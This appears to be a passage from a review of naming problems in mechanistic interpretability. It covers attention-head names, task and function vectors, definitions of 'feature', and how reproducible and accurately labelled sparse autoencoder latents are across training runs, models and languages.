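That was good evidence that the heads matter for copying out of long texts, but weaker evidence that they handle retrieval in general. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) objected that the score could miss heads that help a model paraphrase a passage or reason about it, and proposed a different kind of retrieval head. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) uses the longer name "copy-paste retrieval head" for the original kind. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) adopts Wu and colleagues' definition but gives the threshold as 0.01, which may be a misprint. If it is not, the name could cover many more heads, because Wu and colleagues found that between a quarter and half of all heads scored between 0 and 0.1.

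A name can also cover less than its readers assumed. Researchers had published a ranking of "Gaze Heads" in a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) compared the ranking with the heads that carry out each step when such a model goes through a series of picture panels. The Gaze Heads were real, but they did one step of the task, reading the next panel. The published top 100 included 23 of the 32 heads that do this, against about three expected by chance, but none of the 16 heads that choose the language of the answer.

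### How "induction head" came to mean several things

The researchers who discovered induction heads in 2021 gave that name to heads in very small models that combined several behaviours and mechanisms which tended to occur together. A year later, in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, they admitted that they had been "a bit vague" about the definition. They now wanted to study large models, where analysing the weights is much harder, so they defined the heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens. This definition no longer included the connection to a previous-token head, so they had to show separately that heads with the right behaviour also had that connection.

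The same paper also describes the induction head as "a circuit", which would include the previous-token head. Later authors have followed both uses. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines induction heads as a circuit of at least two heads. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) also uses the term for the pair, so it calls the later head "the induction head proper". Barez and colleagues distinguish the pair from the single head by calling it an "induction circuit", as does *What Survives the Reset* (2026). This usage is clearer, because otherwise a reader who learns that a model has four induction heads cannot tell whether that means four heads or eight.

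Even authors who use the name for a single head apply different criteria. *What Survives the Reset* requires an average attention score above 0.3. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) also used attention alone, and found that about 3% of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3-8B, or roughly 30, scored 0.3 or more. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) required a head to be in the top 5% for both attention and copying. Seven heads qualified in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a closely related model that also has 1,024 heads.

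Some of that gap may reflect real differences between the two models, but the rules alone could produce a large gap. A fixed cut-off can select any number of heads, including none, while a top-5% rule always selects about 51 of 1,024 heads on each score. If attention and copying were unrelated, two or three heads would pass both by chance.

The choice of rule affects the sycophancy paper's conclusion that "opinion heads" are not induction heads, because a stricter rule leaves fewer induction heads for opinion heads to overlap with. The paper plots both scores for every head, so readers can apply a looser rule themselves.

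A definition could use connections instead. Yamagiwa and colleagues measured how far the directions that one head writes to overlap with the directions that a later head reads from. Their measure adds up the squared cosines of the angles between the two sets of directions:

PK = cos²θ₁ + cos²θ₂ + … + cos²θₘ

The result is 0 if the two sets are perpendicular and *m* if they coincide, where *m* is 64 for GPT-2 Small. In a two-layer model, the measure was high only for the pairs linking two previous-token heads to the strongest induction head, as expected from the account of the circuit. In GPT-2 Small, previous-token heads scored highly with induction heads, but one of them, L4H11, also scored highly with many other heads. A strong connection to a previous-token head is therefore not enough to identify an induction head in a larger model.

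### Copy suppression: two names for one mechanism

Some names were coined separately and later merged, with support from experiments. Wang and colleagues found heads that lowered the probability of the correct name in the John and Mary sentences, and called them negative name mover heads. The 2022 study of induction heads found heads that recognised a repeated sequence and lowered the probability of the token due to come next. It called them "anti-copying prefix search" heads, which McDougall and colleagues shortened to anti-induction heads.

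McDougall and colleagues suspected that both groups of heads were doing copy suppression, which makes a word less likely when the model is about to repeat it. This would explain why these heads seemed to work against the right answer in both tests, since that answer was a word that had already appeared and that other heads were promoting.

They tested the idea on L10H7 in GPT-2 Small, first by calculating from its weights. They calculated what the head would write after attending to each token in the vocabulary. For 84.7% of tokens, the attended token was among the ten that the head suppressed most. They then calculated where the head would attend if the model were about to predict a given token. For 95.7% of tokens, that token attracted the most attention.

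Next they deleted everything L10H7 does except these two behaviours and ran the model on ordinary web text. They measured how far the model's predictions moved from normal, and compared this with the effect of removing the head's direct contribution altogether:

share explained = 1 − (shift with only copy suppression kept) / (shift with the contribution removed)

The share would be 0% if the trimmed head did no better than having no head at all, and 100% if it behaved exactly like the original. For L10H7 the share was 76.9%, which leaves nearly a quarter of the head's effect unexplained.

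To link the two older names, McDougall and colleagues scored heads in several families of models on both the John and Mary task and the repeated-sequence test. Among heads that suppressed the expected token in both, the two scores were strongly correlated. It is therefore reasonable to treat the names as synonyms when they refer to L10H7 in GPT-2 Small. The case is weaker for other models. The version published in 2024 also reports copy suppression heads in Llama-2 models, but it finds that they are weaker in larger models and does not establish how they work there.

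The study also found that when researchers disable the name mover heads, later heads partly make up for the loss in different ways. L10H7 and a similar head, L11H10, accounted for 39% of this recovery because they had less to suppress. Backup name mover heads helped by starting to copy the name themselves. Both groups push the answer in the same direction, so a classification based only on that effect would have hidden the difference between them.

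"Anti-induction" and "copy suppression" were recognised as synonyms, but people still use "anti-induction" in different ways. It used to mean suppressing C after the text A B C … B. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) instead defines it as copying backwards, which here means predicting A, the token before the earlier B. The paper has a separate entry for copy suppression heads, so it uses the newer name correctly and gives the older one a new meaning.

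### About forty kinds of head

*Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gathers names from across the literature and describes about 40 kinds of head. It sorts them into four stages modelled on human problem-solving: recalling knowledge, identifying what is in the text, reasoning, and preparing the answer. This arrangement helps newcomers find heads with related jobs, but it separates heads that work together, such as previous-token heads (second stage) and induction heads (third stage), which form a single circuit.

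The survey explicitly records one pair of synonyms, "inhibition head" and "suppression head". It uses "Negative Head" for a head that favours negative answers to yes-or-no questions, whereas McDougall and colleagues use the term for heads that lower the probability of particular tokens. The survey still listed "Negative Name Mover Head" as a separate kind a year after the first version of the copy suppression study.

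It is sometimes hard to tell whether a new name describes a new mechanism. *The Anxiety of Influence* (2026) proposes the name "Bloom filter heads", after a compact data structure that checks whether an item has probably appeared before. It argues that these heads are distinct from duplicate-token heads, partly because nobody had described duplicate-token heads as Bloom filters. If duplicate-token heads turn out to do the same check, the new name is a synonym, though the paper explains the mechanism better.

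These examples were chosen because their names collide, so they don't show how often collisions occur. The survey's total of about 40 names is a count of kinds, and the pair of synonyms it mentions was noticed incidentally. Estimating a rate would require drawing a random sample of papers and checking each name against the heads it describes, as Goodwin and colleagues did for plant specimens.

### Task vectors and function vectors

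"Task vector" is a homonym that can confuse even a careful reader, because both meanings date from about the same time and both concern getting a model to do a task. In work published in 2023, Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues used it for a difference between two sets of weights. They trained a model further on some task and subtracted the weights it had started with:

τ = θ(after training) − θ(before training)

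Adding τ to the original weights improves the model's performance on the task, and subtracting τ tends to worsen it. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) place this idea in an older tradition of arithmetic with word vectors, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector close to "queen".

Later in 2023 Roee Hendel and colleagues used the same term, "task vector", for an activation. They showed a model a few examples of a task, such as fruits paired with their colours, and recorded the activations at the end of the prompt in one layer. When they inserted these activations into a run without the examples, the model could often still do the task, even though its weights had not changed. For GPT-2 Small, a task vector in the first sense would have about 124 million numbers, one for each weight, while one in the second sense would have 768, so adding them together would be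 meaningless.

Also in 2023, Eric Todd and colleagues introduced the "function vector". To compute it, they selected a few attention heads that had a causal effect on the task, averaged each head's output over many prompts and added up the averages. Zheng and colleagues describe these heads as capturing the core of a task and triggering its execution.

A function vector is an activation, so it resembles the second kind of task vector much more than the first kind does. The second kind includes everything present at a position, whereas a function vector includes only what certain heads contribute. Whether the two names are synonyms depends on whether the vectors have the same effects, which researchers can test by substituting one for the other. The first kind of task vector is a difference between weights, so it is distinct from both without any such test. Researchers could avoid the ambiguity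 by writing "weight task vector" or "activation task vector".

### What counts as a feature

In an informal essay, a former interpretability researcher distinguishes three uses of "feature". Some people mean the basic steps or variables of the algorithm that a network carries out. In practice, most mean an important property of the input that the network represents and that researchers can manipulate to change the network's behaviour in a sensible way. In much theoretical work, features are given at the start as part of the input to a toy model.

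His example is a network that takes pictures of red and blue eggs and cubes and outputs a name for each object. Suppose it detects the colour and the shape, then combines them to produce the name. Researchers could describe it with two features, redness and cubeness, or with four, one for each kind of object. If they tested it on only 20 pictures, they could even list 20 features, one per picture. All three descriptions would correctly predict the network's answers on those pictures.

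Only the two-feature description matches the steps this network takes, so it is the right one under the first definition. But the four-feature description is useful for testing the network's behaviour on each kind of object. The essay therefore places the definitions on a spectrum from memorised cases to the true parts of an algorithm. It adds that researchers have identified the true parts with confidence only in toy models trained on simple algorithmic tasks.

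The features in a model therefore can't be counted for a catalogue until someone defines "feature". A large sparse autoencoder may not settle the number either. Its dictionary could plausibly grow from two entries to four and then to 20, because a larger dictionary lets it represent each picture with fewer active entries.

This is a good reason to call the entries "latents", as many authors now do. In statistics and machine learning, "latent" has long meant a variable inside a model that nobody observes directly. Unlike "feature", it does not imply that the original network uses the entry. But the word has other uses too. Zheng and colleagues, for example, use "latent vector" for a model's ordinary representation of a token.

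Usage is still mixed. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah described an autoencoder that had "resolved 13 million features" and suggested that the full number might be at least a hundred times greater. In the same collection, he corrected his team's earlier definition of a linear representation as one in which each feature corresponds to a direction. That definition had conflated the claim that every feature is one-dimensional with the claim that features combine by addition and become more intense by scaling.

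Olah now wanted "linear" to mean only the latter, which allows features with several dimensions. The days of the week might form such a feature if the model places midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday. He expected these definitions to change again, and thought they should. What a paper means by "linear representation" therefore depends on when it was written.

### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

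The field's own name has the same trouble. Saphra and Wiegreffe found four uses of "mechanistic" in "mechanistic interpretability":

| Use | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network |
| Broad technical | Any research on a network's internals |
| Narrow cultural | Work by people from the mechanistic interpretability community |
| Broad cultural | All interpretability research, especially on language models |

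Olah introduced the term in 2020 to distinguish the study of circuits from most interpretability research of the time, which concerned images and usually highlighted the pixels that most affected an answer. The term spread when his colleagues turned to language models, where other researchers had been examining neurons, attention and internal representations for years. Some of that work also used causal experiments and so met the narrow technical definition without carrying the label.

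A study that only correlates activations with parts of speech is mechanistic in the broad technical sense but not in the narrow one. Whether it is mechanistic in the narrow cultural sense depends on who wrote it. Some researchers want an even narrower definition that requires a complete causal path from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that the account of induction heads would not meet this definition, because it covers only part of the path.

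They argue that, because of the split, newer work often reinvents older methods and repeats old debates about correlation and causation. If so, the problem resembles that of biologists who miss papers because they search for only one name of a species. Their evidence is a history of the two communities and many pairs of similar papers. It is persuasive about the overlap, but it doesn't establish how much of the repetition came from the word and how much from people not reading outside their own circle.

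### Module names in software

To study an attention head, researchers have to find it in the code, and model families use different names for equivalent parts. In the widely used Hugging Face library, the list of layers is `transformer.h` in GPT-2 and `model.layers` in LLaMA, so code that uses one model's name for the list fails on the other.

Tools have dealt with this in two ways. TransformerLens rebuilds each model with consistent names, but someone has to do this for every new design, and the copy can differ slightly from the original. NNsight runs the original code and keeps its inconsistent names. Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, added a layer on top of NNsight that translates the names:

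| Part | GPT-2 | LLaMA | nnterp |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of layers | `transformer.h` | `model.layers` | `layers` |
| Attention block | `attn` | `self_attn` | `self_attn` |
| Final normalisation | `transformer.ln_f` | `model.norm` | `ln_final` |

The original names still work, like the aliases in a gene record. Dumas reports that the tool covers more than 50 model variants, though the paper gives the number of model families as 16 in one place and 21 in another. Users can supply their own list of equivalent names for a model that the tool doesn't recognise.

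Matching names are not enough if the parts behave differently, so when nnterp loads a model, it checks that the outputs have the expected shape and that changing them affects the result. An update to the Hugging Face library changed the form in which Llama and Qwen layers return their results, and many interpretability experiments went wrong without any error message. According to Dumas, nnterp's checks caught the problem on the day of the update. The checks are basic, and he warns that they can miss subtler errors.

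Names for modules are relatively easy to agree on because engineers designed the modules, and anyone can see in the code which one is the attention block. Nobody designed the heads inside that block to do particular jobs. With nnterp, a researcher can access layer 5 of GPT-2 and layer 5 of LLaMA by the same name, but has to run experiments to find out whether any parts of the two layers do the same thing.

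## Experiments on whether features and their labels can be relied on

A name for a feature is useful only if other researchers can find that feature. The easiest test is to train two sparse autoencoders on the same language model's activations, changing only their random starting values, and check whether the two dictionaries contain the same latents. If a latent appears in only one dictionary, its presence depends partly on chance, and a name for it may refer to nothing in another researcher's dictionary.

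### Matching two dictionaries

A sparse autoencoder calculates its coefficients *z* from the activations *h*, then uses them to make the approximate copy *ĥ*:

*z* = σ(*Eh* + *b*)

*ĥ* = *Dz* + *c*

*D* is the dictionary, *E* is a second table of learned weights, *b* and *c* are learned offsets, and σ is a step that sets most of the coefficients to zero. Some autoencoders use a rule called TopK instead of a penalty to keep the coefficients sparse. TopK keeps the *k* largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero.

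Because retraining changes the numbering of the latents, researchers match them by direction, using the cosine of the angle between two directions:

cos(*d*, *d′*) = (*d* · *d′*) / (‖*d*‖ ‖*d′*‖)

The cosine is 1 for two directions that are the same and 0 for two that are perpendicular. An algorithm then pairs each latent in the first dictionary with a different latent in the second so that the average cosine is as high as possible. A pair counts as a match if its cosine reaches a threshold, often 0.7.

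Suppose one dictionary has two latents, pointing along the horizontal and vertical axes of a plane, and another has two latents at 45° and 135°. Both can reconstruct the activation (3, 4) exactly, the first with coefficients of 3 and 4 and the second with coefficients of 4.95 and 0.71. But each latent is at least 45° from every latent in the other dictionary, so the best matches have a cosine of about 0.71. Although the dictionaries cover the same plane, none of their latents match at a threshold of 0.8, while all of them match at a threshold of 0.7.

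Sparsity is supposed to determine which dictionary is better. If most activations lie along the horizontal or vertical axis, the first dictionary can reconstruct each one with a single latent while the second needs two, so training should favour the first. If the activations are spread evenly around the plane, neither dictionary has an advantage, and which one training produces may depend on the initial weights.

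### How many latents come back

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, ran this test on the language model Llama 3 8B with dictionaries of 131,000 latents. Only 30% of the latents in one dictionary had a match in the other. Their rule was fairly strict, since a latent's directions in *E* and *D* both had to reach a similarity of 0.7 with those of the same partner. The share was 42% in Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, with dictionaries of about 33,000 latents. When they trained nine dictionaries on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight.

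Many of the unmatched latents had a clear meaning. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865 out of 1 for accuracy, but its similarity to its partner in the second dictionary was only 0.10. A catalogue based on a single training run would therefore include meaningful entries that other researchers could not find in their own dictionaries, and miss some of theirs.

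Starting dictionaries from the same random seed can make their agreement look better than it is. According to Paulo and Belrose, the developers of a widely used collection of dictionaries for the Gemma 2 models started every one from the same seed. This may partly explain why another team succeeded in matching latents between neighbouring layers of those models. A record of a dictionary should therefore include its seed.

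Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers have been too pessimistic and that high consistency is attainable. They score two dictionaries by the average similarity of their paired latents:

consistency = (1/*n*) × the sum of |cos(*d*, *d′*)| over all *n* pairs

TopK autoencoders with 16,384 latents scored 0.80 on Pythia-160M. This score is the average similarity of the paired latents, not the share that matched. If half the pairs had a similarity of 0.95 and the other half 0.65, the average would be 0.80, but only half would pass a threshold of 0.7. About 83% of the actual pairs had a similarity above 0.58, so most of these latents recurred at least approximately. Song and colleagues also chose each autoencoder's settings to maximise the score, and they used a smaller model and dictionary than the Llama test. Their result shows that good choices can improve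 consistency, and it is compatible with 30% for a large dictionary not tuned this way.

They also show mathematically that two dictionaries that copy the data perfectly must be identical, apart from the order and scale of their latents, if every activation combines at most *k* features, the data cover enough combinations, and no two combinations of that size produce the same activation. Real models are unlikely to meet these conditions, partly because nobody knows how many features there are. In artificial data with 80 true features, dictionaries with 160 latents recovered the features well (0.95) but agreed less well with each other (0.77), because several latents could stand for one feature and different runs settled on different ones. With 800 true features and only 80 latents, both scores were lower, at 0.75 and 0.60.

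Rare features are the least reliable. In the Pythia dictionaries, the latents active least often had an average similarity of 0.51 across runs, compared with 0.96 for those active most often. This is a problem for safety research if a behaviour of interest, such as deception, is rare in the autoencoder's training text.

### Unstable latents in a shared space

Comparing two dictionaries can't show whether a latent missing from one is usually missing. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each latent reappeared. They classed about 52% of the latents as stable, because these reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% as unstable, because these reappeared in at most 5%.

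The average latent had a match in about 75% of the other runs, much higher than the 30% and 42% from Paulo and Belrose. But Gerasimov and colleagues used a different model and smaller dictionaries, and they required a match only between the directions in *D*, so no single percentage describes how reproducible latents are in general.

Removing unstable latents did less damage to the copy and to the model's predictions than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many to allow for their being active less often. Automatic descriptions of unstable latents tended to be about spelling and punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of them, compared with 11.3% of the descriptions of stable latents.

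To find out why some latents do not reappear from one run to the next, Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial activations from 100 known features in a 32-dimensional space. Eighty features pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. The autoencoders found the 80 nearly every time. They also recovered the plane, but the features in it reappeared only about a quarter of the time because each run divided the plane differently, as in the 45° example.

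Something similar seems to happen in GPT-2. Together, the unstable latents from one run occupied a subspace (a flat region of the full space, like a plane within a room) that closely approximated the subspace from other runs. But by the study's measure, this subspace spans around 60% of the available dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable latents. Two subspaces of that size overlap considerably by chance, and a single name for so much of the space would be of little use. The artificial data show that rotation within a shared subspace can make latents unstable but, as the researchers acknowledge, not that it explains every unstable latent in GPT-2.

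With more training, the unstable share fell but levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. The type of autoencoder made more difference. Those trained with a penalty on the coefficients had almost no unstable latents (0.3%) and 81% stable ones, but they captured only 83% of the variation in the activations, compared with 89% for TopK at a similar sparsity. Paulo and Belrose also found the penalty version more reproducible. Song and colleagues instead found TopK the most consistent type, possibly because their penalty-trained dictionaries contained many rarely active latents, which lowered the average.

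Another remedy is to penalize the weights themselves. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added such a penalty to TopK autoencoders for a small Pythia model. The share of live latents that matched across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. However, most of the dictionary died, leaving 1,699 of 16,384 latents in the version whose survivors they counted. Thirty-five per cent of 1,699 is about 600, while 2% of the full dictionary is about 330, so the number of reproducible latents grew far less than the percentages suggest. They suspect that most of the benefit comes from having a smaller dictionary, but they did not test this by training an ordinary autoencoder of that size.

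### Splitting, absorption and canonical units

The size of a dictionary affects what its latents mean as well as how many there are. In 2023, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found a latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. A larger dictionary had three latents in its place, one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded text. Researchers call this feature splitting. The broad latent and the three narrow ones can all be accurate, whereas a taxonomist who splits a species claims that the old group was a mistake.

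Some researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would give a final list of features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a list canonical if it is unique, complete and made of parts that cannot be divided further. They tested completeness by "stitching", or adding latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. If a new latent improves the reconstruction of the model's activations, it holds information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If the reconstruction gets worse, the latent repeats information already there, and the researchers use it to replace its equivalents in the smaller dictionary.

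Both kinds appeared in GPT-2. A dictionary of 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", but the nearest latent in a dictionary of 768 had a similarity of only about 0.3. On text that activated the "make sure" latent, the smaller dictionary's error rose by 0.59, about twice as much as the larger dictionary's. The smaller dictionary was incomplete, because 657 of the 1,536 latents had no close match in it.

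Larger dictionaries have the opposite fault of combining features that could be separate. With three colours and three shapes, a small dictionary can have six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and use two of them to represent a blue square. A larger dictionary can have nine, one for each combination, and use only one. Training favours the larger set because it is sparser, with fewer latents active at once, although it adds no information.

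Leask and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice by training a second autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 latents. It approximated each latent as a sum of about four entries from a list of 2,304. The entries for an Albert Einstein latent included scientists, famous people, Germany and words that start with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a latent's entries, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The entries captured only 55% of the variation in the directions, so they leave out a good deal of what distinguishes one latent from another.

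Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size gives a canonical list and that researchers should choose a size to suit the task. They tested two language models and no very large dictionaries. Their results make it unlikely that a bigger dictionary alone would give a canonical list, but do not rule out that another method could find canonical units.

Sparsity also causes absorption, which David Chanin and colleagues described in 2024. If one latent responds to words beginning with L and another to the word "lion", both should be active on "lion", but activating only the specific one is sparser. The general latent then comes to respond to words beginning with L except "lion". Its strongest examples would all fit the label "begins with L", so someone who labelled it from them would miss the exception.

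### Whether latents form a hierarchy

Biological names belong to a hierarchy of species, genera and families. If latents also formed a hierarchy, a broad name could survive when a larger dictionary split the latent it referred to. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether latents form one in six types of autoencoder trained on image representations. They linked latents as parent and child according to how often the two were active together, then checked the links. For instance, a child should be more specific than its parent, and the children of one parent should resemble each other. The parent should also be active whenever a child is, generally at least as strongly.

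About a third of the latents in a standard TopK autoencoder fitted into a hierarchy, and most children in it were more specific than their parents. But the hierarchy was shallow, with few latents below the second level. Only one of the methods designed to encourage structure produced many deeper latents. Another method fixed the hierarchy in advance, which made parents and children active together, but its children tended to be more abstract than their parents or to have no clear meaning.

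Grandien and colleagues also found what they call soft absorption, in which the parent latent stays active but weakens as the child gets stronger. They call it hard absorption when the parent switches off completely. A researcher who used the strength of a "tennis" latent to judge how much tennis a picture contained could underestimate it in a close-up of a racket, because a "racket" latent might weaken the "tennis" one.

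Some of the groups combined things that a taxonomist would separate. One put angels with birds, presumably because both have wings. Another, for "pool", contained swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables. The autoencoder had learned from CLIP, a network trained on pictures with their captions, and the researchers attribute this group to the shared English word. The study covers only images, so hierarchies in language models may be better or worse.

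### Looking for the same feature in another model

Cosine similarity cannot meaningfully compare directions from different models, because each model has its own coordinates. The first number in a direction from GPT-2 Small does not correspond to the first number in a direction from another model. Researchers have to compare how features respond to the same text instead.

In 2024, Wes Gurnee and colleagues looked for individual neurons that respond to the same inputs across GPT-2 models trained from five different seeds. Between 1% and 5% of the neurons did so consistently. Researchers have since extended the search to latents and to models with different designs.

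In *What, Where, and How*, Wilam (2026) argues that universality involves several questions with different answers. The study compares two models trained to write code, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B, on 58 concepts from Python and 57 from Rust. Code suits this comparison because a programming language's grammar provides the list of concepts in advance.

For a concept such as the `for` loop, Wilam wrote some prompts in which "for" starts a loop and others in which the word appears without starting one, such as in a comment. Wilam then took the neurons that were active on every loop prompt and removed those that were also active on every non-loop prompt. If 200 neurons are active on every loop prompt and 180 of them are also active on every non-loop prompt, the remaining 20 are specific to the concept, and its score is 10%.

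Largely the same concepts had the most neurons of their own in both models, with rank correlations of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. For both languages, the concept-specific share peaked at around layers 17 to 19 in Qwen but at layers 6 and 7 in DeepSeek. The sets of neurons also grew differently from layer to layer. For keywords such as `import` and `break`, Qwen had a burst of active neurons in its second and third layers, while DeepSeek had almost none until about the tenth.

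On this evidence, the two models could share a name such as "import detector" but not a location such as "layer 18". But similar rankings don't show that individual neurons match, because two models can both have many neurons for `import` without any neuron in one doing the same job as one in the other. Wilam also used the same cut-off for an active neuron in both models, so some of the difference in location could come from the scale of their activations. Only a study with more models could show which differences are typical.

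### How a language model writes and scores a label

Researchers can't read through millions of latents, so they have language models describe them. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, explain the usual procedure. A program collects passages that activate the latent, and a language model writes a label, which is a short description of what the passages have in common. A language model then uses only the label to predict how active the latent will be on other passages. The label's score is the correlation between the predictions and the real activations.

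A simpler method asks the model whether the description fits each passage. Half of the passages activate the latent and half do not, and the score is often the balanced accuracy:

score = ½ × (share of active passages accepted + share of inactive passages rejected)

Suppose a latent responds to the letters "coff". Of 100 passages that activate it, 95 mention coffee and five mention coffins. The label "coffee" fits 95 of these and, correctly, none of 100 inactive passages about other things. Its score is the average of the two accuracies, ½ × (0.95 + 1.00) = 0.975, even though the label is wrong about what the latent detects. Random passages seldom mention coffins, so the mistake rarely lowers the score.

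Ronge and colleagues found such a latent in a public set of dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B. Latent 29/30028 (the first number is the layer) has the automatic label "references to coffee", but it also responds to "coffin". They confirmed the error by steering, which means raising or lowering a latent's contribution while the model writes. Given a sentence about a funeral that broke off after five people "lowered the", the model normally wrote about a coffin. When the researchers suppressed the latent, the model wrote about a casket instead.

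Another latent, 18/9463, has almost the same label, "mentions of coffee and related terms", and in its case the label is accurate. It responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese, though it missed some specialist words, such as "ristretto". Increasing it made the model name coffee as its favourite drink instead of a margarita. Someone searching by label could easily pick the wrong latent, but the identifiers distinguish the two.

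A third latent had a label about exposure to hazards and influential experiences, but it also responded to exposure in photography. Ronge and colleagues looked for revealing cases, so their examples show that these errors happen, but not how often. They also found abstract latents with accurate labels, including one for regret and mourning.

A label for an autoencoder latent can score well even when the language model has learned nothing. Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. Automatically generated labels for the latents could score highly, but few of the latents reappeared when the researchers changed the seed. Testing whether a latent reappears therefore detects a failure that the label's score does not show.

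### Labels in other languages and scripts

A label such as "political leaders" seems to apply to the idea in any language. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tested this with 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. People write Serbian in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a fixed rule converts one into the other, so a latent that responds to meaning should respond the same way to both versions of a sentence.

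Karne took latents from the language model Gemma 3 27B that were active on both an English sentence and a reworded Russian version, and kept those whose labels described a topic. The labels came from Neuronpedia, a public website that researchers use to look up latents. The next step was to count how often each latent failed to respond to the same content in another form:

| Layer | English, reworded | Russian, original wording | Serbian, Latin script | Serbian, Cyrillic script |
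|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the failure rate for Serbian averaged 30.1% across the two scripts, about four times the rate for reworded English. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because Karne selected latents that already worked in English and Russian. Comparing the two Serbian scripts avoids that problem, since the selection used neither. At layer 53, latents failed on the Cyrillic version 1.35 times as often as on the Latin one, though the sentences had the same words and meaning. Serbian Cyrillic is probably the rarest of the four forms in the model's training text, which would explain the order of the results, but the study did not vary the training text.

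The latents were not simply tied to English. When an English and a Russian sentence had the same meaning, 39% of the latents active for either sentence were active for both, compared with 13% for unrelated sentences. Some failures may also be less serious than they look, because the test examined only the last token of each sentence, and a more general latent may have responded when a specific one was inactive.

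Someone who used a "deception" latent to monitor a model could miss deception written in a less common script, and the label would not indicate this limitation. A label could list the languages in which it has been tested.

### Semantic regexes, a controlled vocabulary

Accurate free-text labels can still use different words for the same thing. Two latents in different layers of Gemma 2 both respond to the word "Advertisement", but a language model labelled one "the word Advertisement" and the other "advertisement markers". In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) replaced free text with a small formal language. They developed it by examining thousands of latents by hand and adding an element whenever they found a recurring pattern the language could not express.

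| Element | What it matches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol | An exact string | `[:symbol color:]` matches only "color" |
| Lexeme | Any form of a word | `[:lexeme color:]` also matches "colors" and "coloring" |
| Field | Words in a category | `[:field color:]` matches "red" and "blue" |
| Context | A pattern, but only in text on a given topic | A colour in politics: "Green Party" but not "green apple" |

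Elements can follow one another, so `[:field political title:][:field last name:]` describes a latent for politicians' surnames after their titles. The notation also separates the two coffee latents, since the one that responds to coffins could be labeled `[:symbol coff:]` and the other `[:field coffee:]`. A language model that saw only passages about coffee could still choose the wrong label, because the stricter vocabulary gives it no more evidence.

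In automatic tests, the formal descriptions were about as accurate as ones in ordinary language, and they were more consistent. When Boggust and colleagues had a language model describe the same latent several times from different samples of text, its formal descriptions were identical 33.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% and 0% for two methods that use ordinary language. Formal descriptions of one latent can still differ because the language fixes the grammar but leaves the choice of words open, whereas the Gene Ontology gives curators a list of defined terms to choose from.

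The researchers also tested the descriptions on 24 AI experts from their own institution. Each participant read a description of a latent and wrote three phrases that should activate it and one similar phrase that should not. The score was the difference in activation between the best of the three and the similar phrase. For nine of 12 latents, participants did as well or better with the formal description.

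Extra detail in ordinary-language descriptions sometimes misled participants. One latent responded to "expected to", and its description added that the phrase often expresses anticipation. A participant therefore offered a sentence about not knowing the meaning of "expected to" as a near miss, but it activated the latent strongly. The formal description, `[:lexeme expect:][:symbol to:]`, avoided this problem. Another formal description, `[:field days of the week:]`, was too brief. It led people to write "Monday" on its own, although the latent responded much more strongly to days within sentences.

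The study was small, and the researchers chose latents for which both kinds of description were accurate. It shows that experts can learn the notation quickly and often benefit from it when the label is right. Most automatic labels have not been checked for accuracy, so the benefit in ordinary use may be smaller.

### What could bear a name

A latent together with its dictionary is the safest thing to name. If somebody archives the dictionary, "latent 9463 in the layer 18 dictionary" will always refer to the same direction, as a type specimen does, whether or not anyone ever finds it again. Naming anything broader requires more evidence:

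| What bears the name | What a record would need | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A latent with its dictionary | The archived dictionary, the model version and the latent's number | The name may have no use outside that dictionary |
| A latent on its own | The share of new training runs in which it returned, and the matching rule | Many latents fail, especially rare ones |
| A subspace | A stored set of directions that span it, and a measure of overlap | The region found in GPT-2 is too broad to mean much |
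| A family of latents | The members and the rule for including them | Somebody has to decide the boundaries |

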